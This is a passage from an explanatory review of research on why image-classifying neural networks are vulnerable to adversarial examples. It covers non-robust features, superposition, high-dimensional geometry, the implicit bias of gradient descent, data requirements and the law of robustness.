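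Their main experiment tests whether real images contain such features. For each training image, they chose a target class, made a small adversarial change so that a standard network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, since a picture of a dog may have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. In one version the target class was random, and in the other it depended on the true class, so every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. The table gives percentage accuracy on the ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

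| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed images, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed images, target fixed by true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10. A network that learned what a dog looks like from this training set would call every dog in the test set a cat, and would score about 0%. The new network must therefore have learned mostly from the adversarial changes, and what it learned also applies to unaltered photographs.

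A second experiment removed the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues started with a network trained to resist attacks. For each training image, they took another image, chosen without regard to the label, and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same activations in the robust network's last hidden layer as the original did. The new image therefore contained the features that the robust network used, and its other features were unrelated to the label. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they made the images with a standard network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the images, so the images did not merely encode that network's weights.

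Shared fragile features would also explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from those images.

If this account is right, part of what makes networks generalise also makes them fragile. On the feature-learning view, a network generalises by matching regularities in the data, and ordinary training doesn't restrict it to regularities that people can see.

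### Adversarial examples without useful features

The adversarial changes in the wrong-label experiment might contain faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. They cannot explain the accuracy in the fixed-target version, where visible features point to the wrong class.

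Another objection is that some adversarial examples do not use useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others. A network trained on these examples with the target labels does not learn to classify ordinary images, so they reflect quirks of the classifier they fool rather than patterns in the data.

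Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never ruled out other causes, and that networks will remain vulnerable as long as useful fragile features exist and training does not discourage their use. They add that Nakkiran's examples fit their explanation of transfer, because the examples that carry no useful feature also don't transfer. The reply is sound, but in making it they give up the claim in their title. It also implies that a network without fragile features could still have adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use fragile features from those that use no feature of the data. It calls the latter "adversarial bugs", weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

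Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small, predictive parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to patterns with no visible meaning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are features at all. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

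### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in the network's internal representation. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's space, and its strength is how far the layer's output extends in that direction. Only 20 directions in a 20-dimensional space can be perpendicular to one another, so if a layer of that size represents 100 features, some must overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs if only a few features are active at once.

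An attacker can activate many features at once. If 100 features are stored as directions spread evenly over 20 dimensions, any two typically overlap by about 0.2. Raising one feature by 0.05 then shifts another by only 0.01. But changing all 99 others by 0.05, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, shifts the target feature by about 1, as much as if it were fully present. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear argument, and an attacker can repeat it at every layer.

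Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed this effect in a small artificial model in 2022. Gorton and Lewis extended their work with a model that squeezes 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. They varied how often each feature was active, from always to a tenth of the time, because rarer features lead the model to use more superposition. Vulnerability, measured as the damage that a small, chosen change to the input does to the reconstruction, rose with superposition, except for one clear dip where the model arranged features in opposite pairs. Training the same models to resist attacks reduced the number of features per dimension.

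For a real network, they used copies of ResNet-18 that others had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of four different strengths, including zero. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary, and its error should be larger when features overlap more. The error was smaller for the more robust networks. Iterative attacks also raised the number of active dictionary entries in the last stage of the network from about 126 to 351.

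The evidence from the toy models is causal, with some reservations. Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it. Robust models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

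In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness but not superposition. Their experiment therefore shows that adversarial training makes a network's features easier to untangle, but, as they acknowledge, it does not show that tangled features make a network fragile. The result also fits the rival account, because a network that has dropped its fragile features has fewer features to store.

### The size of the regions a network is confident about

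Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from a random noise image and adjust the pixels by gradient ascent until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill in two ways. The first is the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions in which the samples vary most and has the same formula as the effective rank R in the theory of benign overfitting. The second uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours.

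| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident region of a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident region of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The standard network classified 94.78% of test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. By the first measure, each of its confident regions extends in almost all of the 3,072 dimensions. Samples from these regions look like noise to a person. On ImageNet, the confident regions of a standard ResNet-50 extend in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while photographs occupy only about 20.

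Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in so many directions passes close to every image, so a small step is enough to enter it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Its expected squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term arises because the ellipsoid cannot extend towards the point in D − d of the directions. In each of those, the point and the centre are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so their squared difference averages 1/6. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 if d is 20 and only 2 if d is 3,060.

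In the simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But changing all 3,072 input values by 8/255 each, the limit in standard tests, moves the input a squared distance of only about 3. The toy model therefore explains why higher-dimensional regions are closer, but not why they are close enough for an attack to succeed.

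More robust real networks should therefore have lower-dimensional confident regions. This trend was clear across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, although none had been trained to reduce that dimension. In the few cases where the dimension fell to around 100, some samples started to look recognisably like a horse, dog or deer.

This correlation does not show which property causes the other, or whether training against attacks changes both. The sampling method makes the cause harder to identify, because it starts from random noise, which already fills all 3,072 dimensions, and stops as soon as the network's confidence passes 90%. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to the noise is enough, and the samples keep nearly the full dimension of the noise. The high dimension would then be a consequence of fragility. Separating these explanations would take a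 different experiment, such as reducing the dimension directly, without training against attacks, and then measuring robust accuracy.

### Information that the classifier discards

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, compare networks with the best possible classifier for the same task. They measure robustness as the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. They find that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best classifier's, where d is the number of values in the input. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, that is about 390 times lower. They report that experiments with trained networks, including ones for ImageNet, match the theory well.

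The idea of compression goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which points out that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixels to 10 scores. A simple example shows how discarding information reduces robustness. Suppose each of the d numbers in an input is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The most robust classifier adds up all d numbers, and an attacker must move the input by a distance of √d to reach its boundary. A classifier that looks only at the first number is equally accurate, but an attacker can reach its boundary by changing that number by 1, even though the other numbers still show the true class.

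This case also connects compression to the high-dimensional regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured. A classifier that ignores all but one direction assigns the same label however far the input moves in the others, so each class's region extends in all of them. Such a classifier has perfect test accuracy here, so generalising well does not protect it from adversarial examples. The 1/√d result shows how fragile a network can be, but does not by itself show that training must produce networks that discard so much.

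### Whether high dimension makes fragility inevitable

Other theorems seem to show that no classifier could do better. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) summarises results by Fawzi, Mahloujifar and their co-authors for inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube. Any division of such a shape into a few classes of non-negligible size leaves most points close to a point in a different class.

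Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a typical point is only about 0.018 from any given equator, and fewer than one point in a million is more than 0.1 from a given hemisphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, a hemisphere has the fewest points near it of any region that covers half the sphere. So if a class covers half the sphere, almost every point outside it is within 0.1 of it, whatever the shape of the class.

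The same applies to errors, even rare ones. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) prove an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error, given a classifier's error rate, for an artificial dataset of this kind. On the same 3,072-dimensional sphere, if a classifier errs on one point in 1,000, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.06. Cutting the error rate a thousandfold raises that limit only to about 0.09.

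These results depend on the inputs being spread over the whole shape, which photographs are not. If photographs of one class have about 20 dimensions, a better comparison is a 20-dimensional sphere, where only about two-thirds of all points lie in a given hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. An attacker can still move an image off the set of natural photographs, but the theorems do not imply that a classifier must make errors there, because inputs outside that set hardly count towards test error. Shafahi and co-authors extended the argument to data from certain generative models, so it also covers some less uniform data.

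Daniely proves a related result for untrained networks with random weights. For a fully connected network with d inputs and sigmoid-like units, some change of relative size τ/√(d − 2) flips the sign of the output with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), unless the output is exactly zero. With 3,072 inputs, a change of about 22% of the input's length is enough in about 98% of networks. Adversarial examples therefore do not require learned features. The result is weaker for convolutional networks on colour photographs, because d then counts the channels at each position, and there are only three.

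Geometric arguments of this kind show that nearby errors exist but, as *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out, they don't explain why the errors are so easy to find. The paper proves that a step along the gradient is enough to find one in random fully connected networks, which supports a weaker form of the linear argument. None of this covers trained networks, where the bias of gradient descent may add to the problem.

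Human vision is the obvious counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable, since it works on the same photographs. Salvatore and colleagues note that networks are nowhere near as robust as people, "or at least the perturbations that fool neural networks do *not* fool humans". Only the second, more cautious claim has direct support, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so people have never faced attacks designed for them as networks have. Still, if every classifier of photographs had errors within 8/255 of nearly every image, no network could have high robust accuracy against perturbations of that size. The most robust networks in the comparison of 18 correctly classify about 70% of CIFAR-10 test images under the strongest standard attacks, whereas the ordinary network classifies none correctly.

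## Whether the bias that makes networks generalise also makes them fragile

Robust image classifiers exist, but ordinary training does not produce them. Some theorists blame the implicit bias of gradient descent. In their view, the same architecture can compute both robust and fragile functions that fit the training data and predict new data equally well, but gradient descent tends to produce the fragile ones. The bias that helps networks generalise would then also make them vulnerable to adversarial examples.

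### A classifier that adds up a hundred clusters

Suppose the inputs fall into k tight clusters, half with the label 1 and half with the label −1. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ are perpendicular to one another and have length √d, where d is the number of values in an input. A simple linear classifier adds up the centres with the signs of their labels,

w = y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + yₖμₖ,

and predicts the sign of w·x. At the centre μᵢ every product except μᵢ·μᵢ is zero, so the score is yᵢd and the prediction is right for every cluster.

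The distance from a centre to the decision boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of w, which is d/√(kd) = √(d/k). With d = 3,072 and k = 100, this is about 5.5, whereas each centre has length 55 and any two centres are 78 apart. An attacker can reach the boundary from a positive centre by subtracting 1% of every positive centre and adding 1% of every negative one. The changed input still contains 99% of its own centre and no more than 1% of any other, but the classifier gives all the centres equal weight, so the hundred 1% changes together cancel the score.

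A two-layer ReLU network with one hidden unit per cluster can do much better. Unit j computes relu(2μⱼ·x/d − 1), which is 1 at its own centre and 0 at all the others, and has output weight yⱼ. Starting from a centre, a change must have length at least 27.7, half the length of a centre, to switch the correct unit off or another unit on. Both classifiers label every centre correctly, but the network withstands changes five times as large.

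### What the theorems prove

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training leads to a fragile solution when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. They relied on Lyu and Li's theorem that gradient flow, once it has fitted the data, approaches a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem. They showed that every such point is fragile for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. With m training examples in d dimensions, a change of length about √(d/m) can flip the prediction on each example, although another two-layer ReLU network withstands changes of order √d.

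Their theorem concerns robustness on the training set, which has to be small. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new inputs drawn from k clusters in d dimensions, and allows much larger training sets. The result requires about k(ln d)² training examples, or 64 per cluster when d is 3,072. With high probability, the network at every stationary point then has low test error, however many hidden units it has. But a change of order √(d/k) also flips the network's prediction on nearly every new input, provided that neither label is confined to a tiny share of the clusters.

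The change is a multiple of the signed sum of the centres, so it is the same, apart from its sign, for every input and every network that training might reach. This matches the behaviour of real networks, where one fixed change can fool a network on many images and adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

Maximising a margin can produce fragile networks because, in networks with hidden layers, the normalised output margin that training increases can conflict with the input margin. The table compares three two-layer networks for the hundred clusters. The middle column gives the squared weight norm, including the thresholds, that each network needs for an output margin of 1 at every centre, with the weights balanced between the layers to minimise the norm.

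| Hidden units | Squared weight norm | Change needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One per cluster, with a threshold | 200 | at least 27.7 |
| One per cluster, no threshold | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| One per label, adding up its clusters | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The most robust network has by far the largest norm because thresholds add much more to the norm than weights do. A weight vector of length 0.02 can turn an input of length 55 into an output of 1, whereas a threshold of 1 requires a parameter of size 1. Adding up the clusters in one unit reduces the norm further. Bartlett's bounds are tighter for networks with smaller weights, so in this example the network with the best norm-based guarantee of generalisation is the most fragile of the three.

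The robust network predicts equally well, however, so accuracy does not require fragility here. The training set is also large enough to learn a robust rule from. Frei and colleagues point out that if the clusters are tight enough, copying the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate and withstands changes of order √d. The fragility therefore comes from the particular solution that training tends to find.

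In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found the same fragility well outside the conditions of their theorem. They trained two-layer networks on random points with random labels, in up to d = 1,000 dimensions and with up to d^1.5 points (about 32,000). At least 92% of the points ended up at or near the smallest margin, and a single change to the inputs, much shorter than √d, flipped the predictions on all of those points. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. Because the labels were random, these experiments show that memorised solutions are fragile but don't test generalisation.

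The assumptions Frei and colleagues make about clusters are also strict. With 3,072 dimensions and 100 clusters, inputs can vary around their cluster centres by only about 0.001 per coordinate. Allowing more variation requires fewer clusters or more dimensions.

Another difficulty is that the predicted attacks are large. A change of length √(d/k) is 1/√k of the length of a centre, or 10% with 100 clusters. The changes that fooled AlexNet averaged 0.0065 per pixel, about 1.3% of an image's length if a typical pixel value is 0.5. For the cluster example to produce attacks that small, a network would have to add up about 6,000 separate features.

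### Feature averaging

Lyu and Li's theorem describes where the weights end up after unlimited training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent for a finite number of steps. They fixed the output weights of a two-layer ReLU network and trained the hidden units from very small starting values. They proved that the weights of every hidden unit with a positive output weight become almost proportional to the sum of the positive centres, and those of every unit with a negative output weight to the sum of the negative centres. The trained network has nearly perfect accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy against changes of order √(d/k). This confirmed, for their setting, a conjecture by Hancheng Min and René Vidal.

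For k clusters, the proof requires at least on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions, which is ten billion for ten clusters if constants are ignored. But when Li and colleagues trained a network on ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, its hidden units averaged the cluster centres as predicted.

Li and colleagues got a different outcome by using more detailed labels. They trained a similar network to predict which of the k clusters an input came from, then added up its probabilities for the positive clusters and for the negative ones to get a two-label classifier. They proved that each hidden unit now aligns with a single cluster centre, and that the classifier withstands input changes of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

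The new labels alone do not guarantee this result. Li and colleagues constructed another network that identifies the clusters almost perfectly and has a training loss close to zero. It is still fragile, because each of its units also responds to the other clusters with the same original label. Gradient descent does not arrive at that network. Its implicit bias therefore helps robustness when each cluster has its own label and harms it when clusters share one.

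They tested this on CIFAR-10, merging the first five classes into one label and the other five into another, and on MNIST, merging the digits into odd and even. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 on the merged labels and one on the original ten, then used both as two-label classifiers. On both datasets, the network trained on ten classes had higher robust accuracy. But ordinary networks trained on all ten classes can have zero robust accuracy in standard tests, so merged classes can account for only part of the fragility. The ten classes may themselves merge finer features that a network averages, such as different views of a dog, but the experiments do not test this.

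Li and colleagues also looked for averaging in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images. They replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network and trained only the new part. When they grouped the ten classes under two labels, the hidden units responded about equally to all five classes that shared a label. When they gave each class its own label, each unit responded mainly to one class. This supports the theory for the last layers of a network, given inputs that earlier training had already sorted into classes, but it does not show that averaging occurs in the layers that process the image.

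Training a network on attacked inputs also changes which features it learns. Binghui Li, who co-wrote the feature-averaging paper, and Yuanzhi Li analysed this in a 2025 ICLR paper. Their artificial images contain robust features, which are strong but appear in few places, and non-robust features, which are weak but appear in many. They proved that ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust features. Adversarial training, which alters each input to raise the loss before every update, strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. This gives a mechanism for the account of Ilyas and colleagues, though the model assumes that both kinds of feature exist.

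### Directions that training never changes

Fragility can also come from the starting weights. As in linear regression, gradient descent only adds combinations of training inputs to a hidden unit's incoming weights. If all the inputs lie in a 20-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space, training leaves the weights at their random starting values in the other 3,052 directions. Ordinary inputs have no component in those directions, so these random values don't affect the network's output on them. But an attacker can add such a component, and the random values can then change the output.

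Odelia Melamed and co-authors proved in 2023 that two-layer ReLU networks trained on data confined to a subspace are vulnerable to small changes perpendicular to that subspace. They also showed that starting from smaller weights or penalising the squared weights makes the network more robust to those changes. The penalty works because it shrinks the parts of the weights perpendicular to the subspace at every training step, and the data doesn't affect those parts.

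Here the remedy does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the unused weights do not affect those predictions. In the cluster example, by contrast, a preference for small weights produces the fragile solution, so whether weight decay should help depends on where the fragility comes from. The result for subspaces applies only loosely to photographs, which do not lie in a flat subspace of so few dimensions.

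### Good predictions before robust ones

In the cluster example, the training set contains enough information to find a robust classifier. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses a linear model in which the training set may not contain enough. Each input has one informative direction, the spike, and d nuisance directions. On new inputs, the spike coordinate has variance γ > 1, and each nuisance coordinate has variance 1. The label is noiseless and equals the spike coordinate divided by √γ. The learner does not know which direction is the spike.

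The n training examples are idealised. They all have the spike coordinate √γ and so the label 1. Their nuisance parts have length √d and are perpendicular to one another, as random vectors in high dimensions nearly are. Gradient descent from zero can only reach linear combinations of these examples, and the best combinations weight them all equally. Let r be the share of the true signal that such a predictor captures. Its errors are

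test error = (1 − r)² + r²d/(γ²n), and

training error = [r(1 + d/(γn)) − 1]².

The first term of the test error is the missing signal, and the second is the effect of the nuisance parts that the predictor picked up along with the signal. These parts affect the training examples more, because each example contains the exact nuisance vector it contributed.

To fit the training labels exactly, r must equal 1/(1 + d/(γn)), which is close to 1 only if n is well above d/γ. But the test error can be small once n is well above d/γ², provided r is close to 1. When n is between these two thresholds, every predictor of this kind with a small test error must far overshoot the training labels.

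Ranade and Sahai illustrate this with γ = 100, d = 50,000 and n = 100. The thresholds are then 5 and 500 examples. The last column of the table shows how much an attacker can change the prediction by moving an input a distance of 10 along the nuisance directions, which leaves its true label unchanged. A typical input has length 224, and the labels have a standard deviation of 1.

| Predictor | Prediction on training examples | Training error | Test error | Effect of the attack |
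|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact fit | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Best combination | 5.7 | 22 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| One pass of SGD | 2.2 to 10.9 | 24 | 0.07 | 2.2 |

SGD reaches the useful region in one pass if its step size is large, here 0.0002. The nuisance part of each new example is perpendicular to those of all earlier examples, so the prediction on the new example depends only on the signal learned so far. Each step removes 2% of the remaining signal error, leaving 13% after 100 steps. The same step multiplies the error on the example just used by about −9. This is harmless unless the example is reused, but a second pass at this step size makes both training and test error much worse.

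The best combination's leftover nuisance weights form a vector of length 0.21. A new input has a random component of about 1 along that vector, so the prediction for it is typically off by 0.21. An attacker who changes the input by a length of 10 along the vector shifts the prediction by 2.1, while a change of the same length in a random direction typically shifts it by only 0.01. Low test error therefore takes far fewer examples than robustness does. With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the same attack on the best combination would shift the prediction by about 0.2.

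The exact fit is less sensitive to the attack than the best combination, but only because it captures just a sixth of the signal. As in the cluster example, a perfectly robust and accurate predictor exists, which uses only the spike coordinate. Gradient descent misses this predictor and learns a fragile one because it has too little information about which direction matters, not because it is biased towards fragile solutions. Ranade and Sahai show that, averaged over all the spike directions consistent with the training data, no linear predictor improves on combinations of the training examples.

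The model is very different from a trained image network. It is linear, and its good predictors have a larger training error than a predictor that always outputs zero, whereas image networks usually fit their training data closely. The model is useful here mainly because it shows that the best available solution can be fragile, even when the labels contain no noise.

### When gradient descent finds robust solutions

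Other theorems show that implicit bias can lead to robust networks. Min and Vidal published one in 2024, again for clustered data and two-layer networks trained by gradient flow. They replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, which raises the unit's output to a power, and proved that training then finds a solution with guaranteed robustness.

The example of the hundred clusters shows why raising each unit's output to a power helps. In the network with one unit per cluster and no thresholds, an attacker can bring a positive centre to the boundary by removing 2% of that centre and adding 2% of each of the 50 negative ones. The 50 small responses add up to 0.98 and cancel the correct unit's response. If every unit cubes its output, each small response is less than a hundred-thousandth, and together they add up to 0.0004. The attacker then has to move the input towards a single negative cluster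 by a distance of 39, which is halfway to that cluster's centre.

Cubing also encourages the units to specialise. The gradient that moves a unit towards a cluster is proportional to the square of the unit's current response to that cluster, so the unit moves most towards the clusters it already responds to most strongly. This specialisation matters because cubing does not make a unit less fragile if the unit still adds up 50 cluster centres first.

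In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a much smaller case in which the maximum-margin solution is robust even with ordinary ReLUs. Their network has one input and two hidden units, and it learns to separate the points −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, 1 away from each point. Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient flow and gradient descent with sufficiently small steps both converge to that boundary.

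Gradient descent gets there very slowly, however. After each unit has specialised in one of the points, the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where the w's are the units' weights and the b's their bias terms. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting values, and the denominator grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that, for almost every starting point, the distance to the best boundary shrinks no faster than this. In their simulations with standard starting weights, convergence was often slower still.

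They call this rate prohibitively slow and expect the same problem in larger networks, because such pairs of units can occur inside them. The practical effect depends on the constant. If it is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the boundary is roughly 0.09 from the midpoint after a million steps and 0.04 after a trillion. The network therefore reaches more than 90% of the best possible robustness within the first million steps, and the slow part of training adds little. Slow convergence would matter much more if the constant were large, or if many such errors added up in a network with many inputs.

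Whether training finds a robust solution in these models depends mainly on whether many small responses can add up to a large one. With only two data points, there are no small responses to add up, and the bias towards large margins leads to a robust boundary. With many clusters behind each label, training finds a fragile solution if the network uses ordinary ReLUs, which add the small responses in full. It finds a robust one if the ReLU's output is raised to a higher power, which suppresses them. Many image networks use ReLUs or similar units, so they meet the activation function condition for fragility. The condition on the data is harder to check, because nobody has shown that the features of photographs behave like many nearly perpendicular clusters.

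## Whether robustness needs more data and larger networks

Another explanation of fragility is that the training set is too small to reveal the robust function, or the network is too small to compute it. This explanation and the one based on the bias of training could both be partly right. In the example of the hundred clusters, there were enough data, and the fragility came from gradient descent. In Ranade and Sahai's model, no linear learner could have done better with so few examples.

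### Why robust accuracy can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a training set can be large enough for good ordinary accuracy but far too small for robust accuracy. Their model has two classes, labelled 1 and −1. An input with label y is the d-dimensional vector yθ plus independent normal noise in each coordinate. The learner does not know θ, which has Euclidean length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise has a standard deviation σ of order d^¼, which is larger than a typical entry of θ.

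A simple learner averages the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and uses the result w as a linear classifier. The table shows the results for d = 3,072, σ = 4.5 and a θ whose entries are all 1 or −1. The attacker can change each number in the input by 0.5.

| Training examples | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 31 |
| 10 | 100 | 98 |

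With one example, w is mostly noise. On a new input, the signal still adds up to about 3,072, while the noise in w is unrelated to the noise in the input and mostly cancels, leaving a random amount of about 1,200. An attacker can choose the sign of each change to the input. The entries of w have an average size of 3.7, most of it noise, so moving every input number by 0.5 against the sign of its entry in w lowers the score by about 5,700. Averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n, so the attack fails once εσ/√n is well below 1. This takes on the order of ε²σ², or ε²√d, examples.

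A better algorithm would not help much. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with fewer than about ε²√d/ln d examples, every algorithm has a robust error near one half. With so little data, the best estimate of each entry of θ is smaller than ε. An attacker can therefore subtract the whole estimate from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones, after which the training data provide no information that separates the classes. For a fixed ε, the number of examples required grows with √d, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph.

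High dimension alone does not create this gap. In a second model, every input number is 1 or −1, and noise flips some of them. An attacker who moves each number by less than 1 cannot change its sign. A classifier that first rounds every number to 1 or −1 is therefore immune, and one example is enough again. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robust accuracy.

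No such shortcut exists for CIFAR-10 photographs. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on them. Under attack, the network still classified every training image correctly, but it classified only 47% of test images correctly, compared with about 87% without an attack. They suggested that the dataset might be too small.

The extra examples do not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and instability, which is how often an attack changes the prediction. Instability can be measured without labels, and adding unlabelled images to the training data improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

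Artificial images help even more. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 million images from a diffusion model.

| Share of generated images (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 50 | 93.3 | 71.3 |
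| 90 | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| 100 | 94.4 | 73.6 |

These robust accuracies come from a slightly weaker attack than usual. The 17-point gain shows that more training images help, but it also counts against the claim that CIFAR-10 is too small. The diffusion model had learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, so those photographs held enough information for a robust accuracy above 70%, at least when combined with the diffusion model's assumptions about images. Adversarial training on the photographs alone did not extract that information.

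### The law of robustness

A network may also have too little capacity to be robust. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that produces it. If a network outputs 1 on an input, an attacker must move that input by at least 1/L to bring the output down to 0, so a small L guarantees robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the true rule does, so that it fits some of the noise. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

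L ≥ √(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to memorise n labels, but keeping the Lipschitz constant L near 1 takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. That is about 96 times the small Inception's 1.6 million weights, so L must be at least about 10, the square root of that ratio. If the theorem applies to photographs, fitting them robustly therefore requires overparameterisation.

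The proof reverses the classical finite-class argument. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value on almost all inputs from the data source. For inputs of length about 1 spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a function with L = 10 differs from its average by 1 or more on fewer than one input in a million. The probability that a given function matches random labels of 1 and −1 on n examples is therefore only about e^(−nd/L²), up to constants. For any of N functions to match the labels, ln N must be at least about nd/L². Since ln N is roughly p, rearranging gives the law.

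The constants matter for a network this small. With 32-bit weights, ln N is about 35.5 million instead of 1.6 million, and the lower limit on L falls from about 10 to about 2.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists the theorem's three main assumptions:

- The labels must contain noise. Otherwise the true rule might be both smooth and simple enough for a small network.
- The parameters must be bounded in size, and small changes to them must change the function only slightly. Bubeck and Sellke show that the bound is necessary for networks with three layers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up the two-layer case, which they left open.
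- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that slowly changing functions are nearly constant, or come from a mixture of sources that do. Normal distributions and evenly covered spheres and cubes qualify.

Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy the third assumption. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), which extends the law to classifiers, notes that isoperimetry improves on a standard bound only when L is below about √d. Under a weaker condition on the inputs, Bubeck and Sellke expect a limit of n√d/p, which is only 1.7 for the small Inception. The relevant dimension may also be much lower than the number of pixels. Salvatore and colleagues' rough estimate is 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs of one class. If the relevant dimension is 20, nd is one million and the small Inception already has enough weights. But the scale of the data also matters, because a sphere of half the radius behaves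 as if it had four times as many dimensions.

Even where the law holds, it constrains only the function's maximum slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the data and still have an extremely small average squared slope. The law therefore does not show that a typical test image lies near a misclassified one.

Having enough parameters does not ensure good predictions either. To show that about nd parameters are sufficient, Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of the right height on each training example. The resulting function fits every label with a small L, but it outputs 0 on any input far from all the training examples, so it does not generalise to those inputs.

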